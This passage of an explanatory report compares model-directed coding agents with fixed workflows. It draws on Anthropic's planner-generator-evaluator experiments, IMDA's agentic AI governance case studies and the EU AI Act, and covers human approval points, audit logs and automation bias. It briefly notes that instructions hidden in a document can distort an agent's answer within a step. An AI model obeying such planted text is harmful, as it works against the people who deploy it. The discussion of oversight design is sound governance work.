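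The next version had three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults back. Before each feature, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. With Opus 4.5, this system built a simple game maker whose games worked. A single agent given the same request cost less than a twentieth as much, but the characters in the game maker it built didn't respond to the controls.

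Anthropic's engineer first tried to simplify the system by cutting it back radically, but couldn't match the earlier results or tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then removed one component at a time. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer was able to stop dividing the work into single features, and the generator then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

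The engineer kept the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the generator started coding immediately and built a less complete product. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. With the new model, the engineer judged the evaluator an unnecessary expense on easier tasks.

Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits from reporting that each new one needs less help. The report is more believable because it also says that the first attempt to cut the structure failed and that the evaluator was kept. But the two applications were different, and the report doesn't include a run of the music program with the old structure, so it can't show whether removing that structure improved the result or only did no obvious harm.

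Other coding agents have become simpler too. Raykar (2025), writing on a software company's blog, reports that OpenAI cut the instructions in its Codex command-line agent from about 300 lines to about 100 for a new model. Anthropic shortened Claude Code's prompt and removed a tool for making several edits at once. These changes show what the developers thought the models no longer needed, but not how the agents performed afterwards.

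The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of work. The teams that removed structure were producing research reports and new software, where many approaches can lead to a good result. Salesforce was mostly automating transactions with rules that its customers had already set and would want to keep however good the model was.

### What an overseer gains

With a fixed sequence, a supervisor knows in advance where a decision will come up. The shop could put an approval step between the eligibility check and the payment. The approver then knows which checks have already run and sees the same information in the same place each time.

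The Singaporean bank OCBC uses approval points in this way, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Its private banking subsidiary has to document where clients' wealth came from. Agents run only when a predefined workflow starts them. They extract figures from tax returns and company reports, draft a memo and check it. A person reviews the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and there is another review before the final memo is used.

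An agent that chooses its own steps can still require human approval. IMDA also describes one such agent, CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent. By default, it can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, run commands or fetch web pages. The user sees what the agent proposes to do next, but has to work out from the history whether it has completed all the steps that should come before.

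Fixed workflows make runs easier to audit. Anthropic's hosted agents write every event to an append-only log, stored outside the control code so that it survives a crash. An auditor can therefore reconstruct a model-directed run. But two such runs may have little in common, so the auditor must judge whether each case needed a check that the agent didn't make. If every refund follows the same four steps, a missing eligibility check is obvious. Salesforce reasonably argues that "the agent decided" is not an acceptable explanation in a compliance review, although a complete record of a bad procedure wouldn't satisfy a reviewer either.

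A record of each step also helps people find a fault and decide who should repair it. Schabert and Peters used such records to trace wrong answers to two badly ordered tests. In another case from IMDA, the compliance company Cyber Sierra found that its agent gave wrong answers because it was reading expired documents. The developers organised the documents by version and expiry date instead of rewriting the agent's instructions. PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-writing system among the person who owns the use case, the risk team, the developers and the staff who approve each draft. Separate steps make this division easier because each group can answer for a known part of the work.

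A fixed sequence also limits what an attacker can do by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. The hidden text may distort the model's answer within a step, but it can't make the agent add a step or call a tool that the program doesn't provide at that step.

### What official guidance asks for

For process-driven tasks, IMDA recommends defining a standard operating procedure (SOP) that the agent has to follow, instead of letting it choose every step itself. IMDA considers it more robust to build the sequence of steps into the workflow than to tell the model to follow it. It also recommends that organisations test before deployment whether the agent follows its SOPs and asks for human approval when it should.

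The same document treats a fixed procedure as one control among several. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and blocking forbidden tools in software instead of mentioning the ban in a prompt. It acknowledges that a model may be the better safeguard where nobody can write a precise rule, as with harmful content. It also suggests not using an agent for some purposes.

The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. In its case studies, companies describe their own systems, some of which are for sale. The framework's preference for built-in sequences is consistent with several of the experiments, but the framework includes no test of it.

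Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the law classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not mention SOPs or require a fixed order of steps, so a company could comply with a model-directed agent if its overseers could do these things. A fixed workflow would not be enough if the person approving its output lacked the time or knowledge to disagree.

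### When approval becomes a habit

Both documents warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The better an agent performs, the more reasonable it seems to approve its actions without reading them. None of the company accounts measures how many bad actions human reviewers let through.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the agent is usually right. Suppose ten of every 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject only 1% of proposals, which is hard to tell apart from approving everything in a week's figures. The shop would learn more by adding a few refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. A fixed approval point makes this test easier to run because every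 review involves the same kind of decision.

Companies can also ask for fewer approvals. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, sorts its own IT requests by how much harm an error would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. IMDA reports the result:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
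| 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing; people do the work |

Engineers approve individual actions for less than a third of the requests, which should leave them more time for each approval. Dayos reports that it saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its ticketing system, but it gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show whether engineers catch more mistakes this way.

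A company can also approve an agent's limits once, before the run begins. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the head of human resources first sets which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. This replaces many small approvals with one that deserves careful attention, but a wrong salary can still go through if the total stays under the ceiling.
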